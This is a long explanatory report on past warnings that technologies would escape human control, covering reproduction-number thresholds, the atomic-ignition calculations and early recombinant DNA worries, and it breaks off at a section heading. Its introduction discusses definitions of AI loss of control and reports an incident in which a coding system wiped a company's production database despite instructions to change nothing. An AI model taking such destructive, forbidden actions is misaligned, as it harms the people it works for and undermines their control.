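# Past warnings that a technology would escape human control, and how they turned out

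## What it means for a technology to escape control, and how a warning can turn out

Since 1942, scientists and others have warned several times that a new technology would start something nobody could stop. They feared a fire spreading through the atmosphere, engineered microbes multiplying outside the laboratory, and programs copying themselves from one computer to the next. Many researchers now warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could slip out of human control, and readers may wonder how the earlier warnings turned out. The world is still here, so perhaps people fear runaway technologies only out of habit.

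The world's survival is poor evidence that past warnings were wrong. Some harms may have been avoided because people heeded the warning. And if a warning that everyone would die had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so every such warning on record is one that did not come true. Counting catastrophes is therefore less useful than asking, in each case, what process people feared, what would have kept it going, and what stopped it or showed that it could never start.

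### What counts as escape

Here, *escape from control* means that a process people started continues or spreads after they try to stop it, or before they can. Most accidents are not like this. When a boiler bursts, it can kill the people standing near it, but the explosion ends without anyone having to stop it.

In deliberate misuse, a person wants the harm and directs it. A pilot who bombs the intended city has kept control of the bomb. Misuse can turn into escape, as when an attacker releases a virus and then cannot keep it out of their own country. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI, defining loss of control as a state that no human intended, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior.

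The meaning of "loss of control" varies outside such definitions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, looked at how other industries use the phrase. In car safety it can mean a skid, and in cybersecurity it can mean that someone has seen personal data without permission. Nuclear regulators apply it both to a chain reaction that ends in an explosion and to a mislaid radioactive source. Of these examples, only the chain reaction resembles escape in the sense used here.

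Even within AI, the two most widely backed definitions of loss of control differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report uses a narrower definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both to a real incident, in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident arguably meets the European definition but not the narrower one, because people regained control easily. For the same reason, it is closer to an accident than to an escape. Stix and colleagues think the disagreement matters in practice because a loose definition encourages false alarms over events that fall well short of loss of control.

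Their remedy is to grade events on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. Escape from control is a matter of persistence. A nuisance program can circulate for years and hurt hardly anyone, while an explosion can kill thousands in a second. People who warn about runaway technology usually predict harm that is both severe and persistent, and they can be right about one and wrong about the other.

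People can lose control of a technology without anything else seizing it. This is plainly true of microbes and chain reactions, which don't seek control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the same point about AI, arguing that human control comes in degrees and can shrink without any AI system gaining it.

### The self-sustaining threshold

Some processes are hard to stop because each step causes the next. A sick person infects others, who infect others in turn. A neutron splits an atom, which releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The *reproduction number*, written R, is the average number of new cases or copies that each existing one causes. Epidemiologists borrowed the idea from demography, where it counted offspring (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019, *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*).

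The process dies out if R is below one, meaning that each step causes less than one further step on average, and grows if R is above one. The *self-sustaining threshold* is the point between, where R reaches one and the process no longer dies out.

After *n* generations, the starting quantity has been multiplied by R to the power *n*. Starting from 1,000 cases, 50 generations would leave about 5 cases if R is 0.9 and about 117,000 if R is 1.1. The two processes would look much alike in the first generation, with 900 new cases against 1,100, but by the fiftieth they differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

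A process below the threshold can still do harm before it fades. At R = 0.9, those 1,000 cases lead to about 10,000 in all, including the original ones. A process above the threshold does not grow forever, because fires run out of fuel and epidemics run out of people to infect. A doomsday argument therefore has to show that a process would pass the threshold and also that it would not die out long before it reached the whole world.

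R also leaves out speed. It measures cases per case, as Delamater and colleagues stress, so it gives no hint whether the new cases come within a day or months later, or whether the disease is mild or deadly. Speed depends on the generation time, the average interval between one step and the next. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, give an approximate formula for how long a growing outbreak takes to double:

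doubling time ≈ ln(2) × generation time ÷ (R − 1)

At R = 1.1 that comes to about seven generations. People therefore have about three weeks before the number of cases doubles if a generation lasts three days, but only seven minutes if it lasts one minute. The definition of escape includes the words "or before they can" because a process that people could stop in principle may still grow too fast for anyone to stop it in time.

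A slow process can also escape control if people cannot see it. Fraser and colleagues modeled containing an outbreak by isolating people who show symptoms. Even instant, flawless isolation works only if each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other before symptoms appear. They estimated that less than 11% of the transmission of SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, happened before symptoms. They put R, the average number of people each infected person infects without isolation, at 2 to 4 for the Hong Kong outbreak. Even at the top of that range, each infected person infected fewer than 0.5 others on average before showing symptoms. For pandemic influenza, they estimated that 30% to 50% of transmission happens before symptoms. Isolation alone then fails once R exceeds 3.3 at the lower percentage, or 2 at the higher. Health authorities contained SARS after about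 800 deaths. The virus that causes COVID-19 still circulates, and Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (2026), name spread by people without symptoms as a key reason.

R depends on the conditions in which a germ or machine spreads as well as on the germ or machine itself. Delamater and colleagues cite estimates for measles that range from 3.7 to 203.3, depending on where and when researchers made them, because the way people live and mix affects how the virus spreads. Epidemiologists reserve the symbol R0 for the value in a population with no immunity and no countermeasures. Vaccination and quarantine lower the effective value, and most precautions against escape are ways of pushing R below one and keeping it there. R can also rise. A pathogen that jumps to a new host often evolves to spread better, as Thompson and colleagues point out, so an outbreak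 that a few simple measures could have contained at first may later need much stronger ones.

Chance can end a process while it is still small. One infected person may happen to meet nobody, and the outbreak then ends even if R is well above one. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, calculated that an outbreak becomes unlikely to die out by chance once the number of infected people reaches about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of R0. That is one or two people for an R0 of 2, and about ten for an R0 of 1.1. A single leak that dies out is therefore weak evidence that the leaked thing could not spread. Thompson and colleagues likewise distinguish, in public health, between an outbreak that fades by luck and one that people brought under control.

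The threshold fits AI less neatly than it fits epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the full European definition, which lists self-replication and self-improvement among the possible sources of the risk. Both have an obvious threshold, which is reached when each copy makes at least one more copy, or each improvement makes possible another at least as large. But the International AI Safety Report also describes a passive form of loss of control, in which people hand over decisions under competitive pressure until they can no longer oversee them, and nobody has an equivalent of the reproduction number R for that process.

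### How a warning can turn out

People tend to sort old warnings into right and wrong. Six outcomes describe the cases better.

- Calculation refutes the warning. Someone works out from known physics or biology that the process would die out, ideally by a wide margin. This can happen before anyone takes the risk, but the answer is only as good as the theory and the numbers that go into it.
- Experiment refutes it. People try the thing on a small scale and watch, or find that nature has been running the same experiment for a long time without harm. A direct trial is no help where the first failure would also be the last.
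- Events overtake it, because nobody ever builds the thing. The warning may have been sound or foolish. History did not test it.
- Precautions avert the harm.
- The harm arrives and bears the warning out, often only in part. The mechanism may be just as described and the damage far smaller, or the damage may come through a route that nobody mentioned.
- The question is still undecided.

How to classify a case can depend on what "under control" means. Thompson and colleagues give three standards that governments have used for epidemics: no transmission within an area, R below one, or severe cases below some tolerable level. COVID-19 today fails the first and, in many vaccinated populations, arguably meets the third. The same ambiguity applies to a technology that has spread everywhere and that people have learned to live with.

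The largest attempt to sort alarms by outcome comes from environmental and health regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and checked each against the scientific literature. The evidence pointed to a real risk in about a third of the cases, and the science was still unsettled in another third. Only four met their definition of a false positive, which required that regulators had acted and that later evidence had shown with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

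Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare and that fear of them should not hold back precaution. Their study supports a narrower conclusion, that a reputation as a false alarm is unreliable, because most of the 88 supposed false alarms they examined were either real dangers or open questions. The study cannot show how often warnings in general prove true, because it includes only cases that someone had already called false alarms, most of them drawn from a few works. Their definition of a false positive also leaves out every alarm on which regulators took no action, so their four false positives do not include the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies contradicted.

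### The self-defeating warning

A warning can also fail to come true because people believed it. In a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) called this a "suicidal prophecy", meaning a prediction that changes what people do, so that the predicted thing does not happen. His essay is about the opposite case, in which a rumor that a bank is insolvent makes it insolvent. By contrast, forecasting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

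A *self-defeating warning* prompts precautions that prevent the harm, which later makes the warning look mistaken. This happens partly because people confuse unconditional predictions with conditional ones. "This will spread" and "this will spread unless we contain it" sound alike in a headline, but a decade without spread after containment is evidence against only the first. People who give warnings often switch between the two, and sometimes they have a motive to, because the unconditional prediction gets more attention.

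The absence of harm is much weaker evidence that a danger was never real if people took good precautions against it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an observer thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real. If real, it would cause harm 80% of the time without precautions and 10% of the time with good ones. When no harm occurs, the observer should lower the probability that the danger was real to about 17% if nobody took precautions, but only to about 47% if people did.

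This reasoning is open to abuse, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the prediction prevented the disaster. If both disaster and calm count in a warning's favor, no outcome can show that it was wrong. Calling a disaster "averted" therefore requires evidence that the precautions acted on the process in question and were strong enough to bring R below one. Preferably, there should also be evidence that harm occurred where people neglected the precautions, or that it stayed away after people relaxed them.

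One of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives shows how such a check can work. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. About 40 million of 200 million people were vaccinated before the program ended, and the epidemic never came. If the vaccine worked perfectly and people mixed evenly, protecting a fifth of the population would have cut R by a fifth, which would have halted the strain only if its R was below 1.25. The vaccine could therefore have prevented an epidemic only if the strain barely spread to begin with, so Hansen and Tickner have good grounds for calling the alarm false. The government had set aside 135 million dollars for vaccine, and the program itself led to some deaths.

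This report covers six earlier warnings, then the one about AI. The six concern ignition of the atmosphere, recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another), computer worms, self-replicating nanomachines, particle colliders, and gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties. In each, people feared a process that would sustain itself, and they left enough calculations, experiments or rules for others to check the fear. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* has a shorter, overlapping list that also includes the worry that radio messages might attract hostile extraterrestrials. This report omits that case because a message does not multiply after it is sent.

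## Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, 1942–1979

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller, one of the group, was more interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the Sun. Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, so they fuse only if they collide at high speed, which in practice requires great heat. Teller hoped that a fission bomb would be hot enough to ignite a tank of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. He also asked whether the same heat could ignite the air.

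Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse. If the energy from each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause at least one more, the reaction would sustain itself and could spread through the whole atmosphere.

Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, described the scene in a 1991 interview, which the journalist John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe said that Teller's question "caused great excitement" and that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how often two nitrogen nuclei would overcome their repulsion and found it "incredibly unlikely". He recalled that Teller quickly agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he returned.

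According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Oppenheimer took the train from Berkeley that summer and talked with Compton at a vacation house on Otsego Lake in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943 and says he left from Los Alamos, but the earlier date fits Bethe's account better. Compton was a good person to ask because the answer depended on how fast very hot air loses energy as radiation, and he had won a Nobel Prize for his work on how light scatters from electrons. He later recalled that he and Oppenheimer wanted further experiments to confirm that the air would not burn.

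When the first atomic bomb exploded, in the Trinity test of July 16, 1945, physicists had experimental support for only part of the case against ignition. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, describes secret accelerator experiments at the University of Notre Dame that supported Compton's estimates of the energy loss. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke think physicists could not yet call ignition impossible. Bethe told Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test, and that his only worry was whether a component he had helped design would work. The two views are closer than they sound, because physicists can set an upper limit on a reaction rate without measuring it.

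In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at the Trinity test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the new conclusions look more certain than those before Trinity.

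Fermi treated the idea as a joke and, just before the test, offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had heard the jokes. When the flash lasted much longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Hitler also heard a cruder version of the fear. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might run on without limit and had received no firm answer. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Speer's remark that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect of ruling a glowing star. According to Nautilus, Germany's physicists gave up on a bomb because they doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because they feared a runaway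 reaction.

### The 1946 report

The calculation survives in detail in a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared how fast fusion would add energy to a body of very hot air with how fast the air would lose it. Their stated policy was to exaggerate the danger wherever they lacked knowledge.

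"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" focuses on reactions between nitrogen nuclei, because oxygen nuclei are more stable and have less energy to release. The most energetic of the likely reactions produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). By comparison, burning a carbon atom in oxygen releases about 4 electronvolts. The paper assumes that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV, although many would release less. It also considers hydrogen, since a bomb over the sea would raise clouds of steam, and concludes that hydrogen's reactions with nitrogen could not add much.

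Next they needed the *cross section*, the effective target area of one nucleus for another. They had no measurements, so they used the full geometric size of the colliding nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10^−24 square centimeters), and assumed that every hit caused fusion. One version of the calculation used 2 barns at all energies, as if the nuclei did not repel each other. The other used 2 barns only above about 8.5 MeV, the energy needed to overcome the repulsion. Below that energy, nuclei could still fuse by quantum tunneling, and the calculation took the probability from a formula by the physicist George Gamow.

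The energy gained per second for each nitrogen nucleus is then

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air (4 × 10^19), σ is the cross section and v is the relative speed of two nuclei. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds that occur at a given temperature, and the factor of one half is included because each reaction uses up two nuclei. With a constant cross section of 2 barns, the gain is 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature in MeV. Physicists often express very high temperatures as energies, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees.

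Hot air loses energy through its electrons. Nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and electrons that swerve past nuclei give off X-rays (bremsstrahlung). Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they carry the energy away. Nuclei share energy with each other much faster than with electrons, so the calculation assumed that the electrons stay cooler than the nuclei, which reduces the radiation and again favors ignition. For each temperature of the nuclei, it used the electron temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it, and this gave the rate of loss.

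The *safety factor* is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of gain. If it is above one, the air cools and the reaction dies out. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an online walk-through of the report, explains that losses are thousands of times larger than gains at lower temperatures. But the safety factor falls as the temperature rises. Wiescher quotes the report's sentence calling this "disquieting" and giving the lowest value, about 1.6, just beyond 10 MeV. At that temperature, about 116 billion degrees, each nucleus would gain 1.3 MeV per microsecond and lose a little over 2.

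The actual margin is larger than 1.6, because that figure assumes that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they collide and that the air is far hotter than a bomb could make it.

The hot region would also have to be large. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 meters through air before it gives up its energy, so most of the energy would escape from a much smaller region. By simple arithmetic, heating just the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV takes as much energy as 22,000 megatons of TNT, about a million times the energy of the Trinity test. The authors estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air this way, so Trinity fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

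This part of the argument is weaker than those numbers suggest. Two nitrogen nuclei can also turn into carbon and oxygen, which stop sooner than alpha particles because they carry more charge. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* calculates that a sphere of 7 meters would then be enough. By the same arithmetic, that sphere would require about 40 megatons, less than the largest hydrogen bomb later released. Konopinski and his colleagues saw that hydrogen bombs might be more dangerous than fission bombs, since less of their energy goes straight into radiation. In the 7-meter case, safety has to depend on the balance between energy gained and energy lost. The reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV, which raises the safety factor by about two thirds.

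The figure of 1.6 did not include one energy loss. In a large fireball, X-rays collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off more of the electrons' energy. The authors wrote in their summary that this extra loss would make a chain reaction in air "impossible".

The report's last page is more cautious. It warns that some "less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going, and that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The government kept the report secret until the 1970s.

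### What the public heard in 1946

Bethe (1946) discussed the fear of ignition in the March 15 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the bomb project, and began by mentioning "much public discussion" of it. The US Navy was preparing to explode atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, at least one of them underwater, and many scientists had written to Bethe about whether water could catch fire. His article appeared five months before Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished their secret report. Nautilus nevertheless calls the fear little known before 1959, and other accounts suggest the same.

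Bethe argued that the air or water around a bomb would be too cool for explosive fusion. It reaches only about 1 million degrees, because a bomb contains a great deal of inert material, such as its firing mechanism and neutron reflector, that absorbs heat. Fusion is very slow even at the centers of ordinary stars, which are at about 20 million degrees. Carbon in the Sun would take several million years to react with hydrogen, at least 10^14 times too slow for an explosion. The rate drops steeply as the temperature falls, so fusion around a bomb must be even slower. For two nitrogen nuclei at 1 million degrees, Gamow's formula gives a factor of roughly 10^−470 in the reaction rate.

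Readers had asked Bethe why stars burn if water at the same temperature would not. He replied that a star stays hot because it is so big and opaque that its radiation can hardly escape. A small pocket of hot water would lose its heat to the surrounding water almost at once. At 20 million degrees, the loss would exceed the energy from the most probable reactions by a factor of at least 10^26. The other way to ignite the water would be to heat an enormous volume at once, which would take a bomb many powers of ten larger than any contemplated.

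Such arguments did not reassure Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures. In a letter to Bethe, which Los Alamos forwarded to the head of the bomb project on March 13, he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics but objected that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what happens "when we push far into new territory". He wrote that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He seems to have feared more for science than for the planet. He thought the public might turn against research altogether if it learned that physicists had gambled on flimsy evidence.

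Bethe's article partly answers Bridgman's worry, though it does not mention him. Bethe agreed that extrapolating to higher energies than physicists had studied would be risky. But nuclei near a bomb move more slowly than those in laboratory experiments, so he was extrapolating to lower energies, where the theory had always held up. Even if he allowed for the strongest possible resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily, the result was many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He offered the stars only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' estimates of the temperatures inside them also rest on theory. This is a good reply to the worry about extrapolation, but it does not settle how small a risk has to be before people may run it, or how to allow for the chance that a safety argument is itself wrong, a problem that came up again with particle colliders.

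The Navy exploded two bombs at Bikini in July 1946, the second underwater. Wiescher quotes the commander, Admiral William Blandy, assuring the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water or "destroy gravity", and that he was not "an atomic playboy".

### Hydrogen bombs and the missing measurements

Bethe had limited his reassurance to bombs already built or designed. He thought any conceivable improvement would probably be safe as well, but he called a detailed study before each such test "absolutely essential". By 1950 the United States had decided to develop hydrogen bombs, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. In another article for the *Bulletin*, Bethe (1950) ruled out ignition by these too, arguing that the Earth is too small. He pointed out that even Jupiter could not hold in its heat well enough to keep nuclear reactions going.

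The measurements that Konopinski and his co-authors had wanted had still not been made. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear program, approved a new cyclotron at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to study fusion reactions, and it began operating in 1952. Alexander Zucker and others used it to collide nitrogen with nitrogen. Wiescher and Langanke report that officials did not directly tell the experimenters why they wanted the numbers. The experiments showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Konopinski and his co-authors had assumed in 1946. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* notes that later measurements suggest the cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn, and using half the assumed value would double the lowest safety factor to about 3.2.

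The United States fired its first full-scale hydrogen device, Ivy Mike, in November 1952. The Oak Ridge results came shortly before that test at the earliest, and may have come after it. Wiescher told Advanced Science News (*Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, 2024) that people early in the test program did not know how reliable their models were, and that in hindsight the models were "pretty good".

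### "Three in one million"

The best-known figure in this story comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. As Inside Science quotes it, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth was more than "approximately three in one million". Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower and the work continued. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which would be nine times stricter.

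Bethe rejected the story in 1976, writing that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. Nautilus also casts doubt on Buck's interview, since many of its quotations repeat almost word for word what Compton had published in a 1956 book.

Compton may well have named some limit. He was weighing the danger against the prospect of a German bomb, and Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations that had settled the question for others. The claim that someone then calculated a chance just below the limit is much harder to believe. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) compares two rates of energy flow, which yields a ratio rather than a probability. Calculating a probability would have required an estimate of how likely the physics was to be wrong, and the report contains no such estimate.

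In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, repeated the number in a *Bulletin* article, "The Ultimate Catastrophe". He warned that a bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the sea, and he wanted someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe's denial responded to this article. Dudley wrote back with new possibilities, and the magazine's editor, Bernard Feld, closed the exchange to keep it from growing out of control.

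### The calculations of 1975 and 1979

A federal official asked the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, the second US weapons laboratory, to look into Dudley's claims, and its director replied within weeks with the computer calculation Dudley had wanted. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, described a simulated explosion that released 375 megatons in a small fraction of a microsecond, from a device far lighter for its power than Livermore thought possible. His staff assumed that nitrogen fuses five times as readily as its geometric size allows, and they kept the cross section at 1 barn even for nuclei moving far too slowly to fuse at that rate. Even so, the air near the explosion cooled quickly by radiation, and the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

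One of Batzel's simpler arguments is that if all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused, and the energy reached equilibrium between matter and radiation, the temperature would be below 1.5 thousand electronvolts, or about 17 million degrees. More than 99% of the energy would be in the radiation. Completely burnt air would therefore be thousands of times cooler than the 10 MeV at which the safety factor came closest to one.

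Batzel's letter also addressed a proposal by the physicist J. R. McNally that fast particles might carry a reaction through the air from nucleus to nucleus, much as neutrons do in uranium, without the air as a whole having to stay hot. The 1946 report had left this possibility open, and it is a good candidate for the report's "less simple mode of burning". Batzel answered that the measured cross sections for the chain McNally considered most dangerous were more than ten times too small. The particles would also slow down too fast, and other reactions would absorb them.

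To test whether a bomb could ignite the sea, the Livermore staff simulated a 500-megaton explosion in water with more than 100 times the natural share of deuterium, the constituent that fuses most easily. Fusion added 0.006% to the explosion's energy. The reaction did not spread even in pure heavy water, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium. Batzel concluded that it was "completely impossible" for the atmosphere or the sea to sustain fusion.

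Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two Livermore physicists, published a more general analysis in *Physical Review A* in 1979. They worked out the conditions necessary for a nuclear detonation to travel any distance through a layer of air or water, and showed that the Earth's atmosphere and oceans do not meet them "under any circumstances". For an ocean to detonate, they had to assume twenty times the real concentration of deuterium and an initial explosion of 20 million megatons (20 teratons), about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961. One popular account mistakenly gives the figure as 200 teratons.

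Batzel's pure heavy water did not burn, although it held far more deuterium than Weaver and Wood's imaginary ocean. The size of the source probably explains the difference. Weaver and Wood's was 40,000 times larger than Batzel's, and a large enough region of hot water traps its own radiation, as Bethe had explained in 1946. Batzel's simulations therefore ruled out ignition by any bomb people might build, and Weaver and Wood could then rule it out for the real air and sea with a bomb of any size. This is as clear a case as there is of a warning refuted by calculation, though the calculation took more than thirty years to reach its final form.

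### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Castle Bravo test. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, as the *Bulletin* notes in its reprint of Bethe's 1950 article. A newspaper report from that April, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, gave the forecast as four to six megatons and the result as about fourteen. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

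The designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. They counted on the lighter form, lithium-6, to absorb neutrons and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium, and they expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron, so the bomb produced far more fuel than they had planned.

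These physicists came from the same laboratory that had judged that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. They were working on the same kind of problem, and they were wrong by a factor of 2.5, which is more than the lowest safety factor of 1.6. The Berkeley group had also misjudged fusion, but in the other direction. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 they thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, and that it later proved very difficult. The expertise of the people who did the ignition calculation is therefore a poor reason to trust it.

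A better reason is that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating an upper limit. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they touched and released as much energy as they could, which left much less room for an overlooked reaction to change the result. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the actual yield, so leaving out a reaction made their prediction wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did overlook a reaction, in which neutrons from the bomb itself turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Wiescher and Langanke point this out, and add that weapons tests temporarily doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The reaction cannot sustain itself, because it releases little energy and uses up the neutron. Like the lithium-7 reaction, though, it began with neutrons that the physicists had not properly taken into account.

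The case against ignition also never depended on the 1.6 alone. Neither Bethe's comparison with the stars nor Batzel's limit on how hot burnt air can get uses it. Bethe's argument has a margin of dozens of powers of ten, so an error as large as Bravo's would make no difference to it. Such an error could have mattered to someone in 1946 who had only the secret report and was considering a much larger bomb. That person would have had good reason to want nitrogen's cross section measured first.

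## Recombinant DNA: the pause, the Asilomar rules and their relaxation, 1971–1982

In 1971, some molecular biologists began to worry about the risks of their own work. They had no upper limit on those risks comparable to the one Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had put on how fast air would burn. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying a foreign gene would spread better or worse than its relatives, and the obvious way to find out was to make such a bacterium.

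*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that researchers put together from different sources, often different species. Many bacteria carry plasmids, which are small loops of DNA separate from the chromosome. An enzyme can cut open a plasmid and cut up another organism's DNA, and some of the pieces then join the loop. Researchers put the enlarged loop back into a bacterium, which copies the loop each time it divides. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, can carry foreign DNA in the same way. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the foreign piece is usually one gene or less and makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA.

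The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common gut bacterium that biologists knew better than any other organism. According to a documentary excerpted in the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), one cell can become 100 billion in a day, which works out to a doubling about every 40 minutes.

### A tumor virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to know how genes work in mammalian cells. His laboratory was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Janet Mertz, one of his graduate students, planned to put the viral DNA into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would copy it. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, the virologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant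 DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack complained of putting such genes into "a bug that grows in your gut" and later called the situation "pre-Hiroshima".

For Pollack's fear to come true, several things had to happen in turn. Some of the bacteria had to get out of the flask and into a person. They had to survive in the gut among the vast numbers of well-adapted bacteria already there, and either keep the viral DNA or pass it to those bacteria. The DNA then had to cause cancer, either by entering the person's own cells or by making the bacteria produce a harmful protein. Finally, each carrier had to infect at least one other person on average. Such an epidemic would have been very hard to stop, because cancers take years to appear and carriers would have looked healthy in the meantime.

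Microbes could easily get out of the flask in laboratories of the time. Biologists drew up liquids by sucking on a pipette, with a plug of cotton between the culture and their mouths. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that when Berg had his staff tested in about 1973, all of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant they had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill.

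There was already some evidence that SV40 did people no harm. Several million people had received it in contaminated early polio vaccines. Experts who reviewed the evidence in January 1973 found no sign of a change in their cancer rates, but thought that only a fuller search could settle the question. This evidence also covered only the effects of the virus on its own, and Pollack was worried about a bacterium that would keep producing the virus's genes inside the body.

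Mertz remembers that Berg first reacted by asking who "this kook" was. He then began consulting other people. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that about eighty scientists at a summer school in Sicily that year stayed up with him until midnight, arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. Berg could find no hard evidence of danger, but he could not convince himself that the risk was zero. He said he would have taken the risk if he had been the only one exposed, but he doubted that he had the right to take it for others. By the end of 1971 he had postponed the experiment, and he never resumed it.

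Mertz's recollections of the decision differ. In the podcast she describes it as something that happened to her, "a little distressing" for a "lowly grad student". Yi, drawing on Mertz's earlier statements, says she told Berg that she would not go on because she had doubts about genetic engineering as a whole. In 1972 she did make hybrids of SV40 and plasmid DNA that could, in theory, have multiplied in *E. coli*, but she sterilized them in an autoclave without testing whether they would.

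### From one laboratory to a worldwide pause

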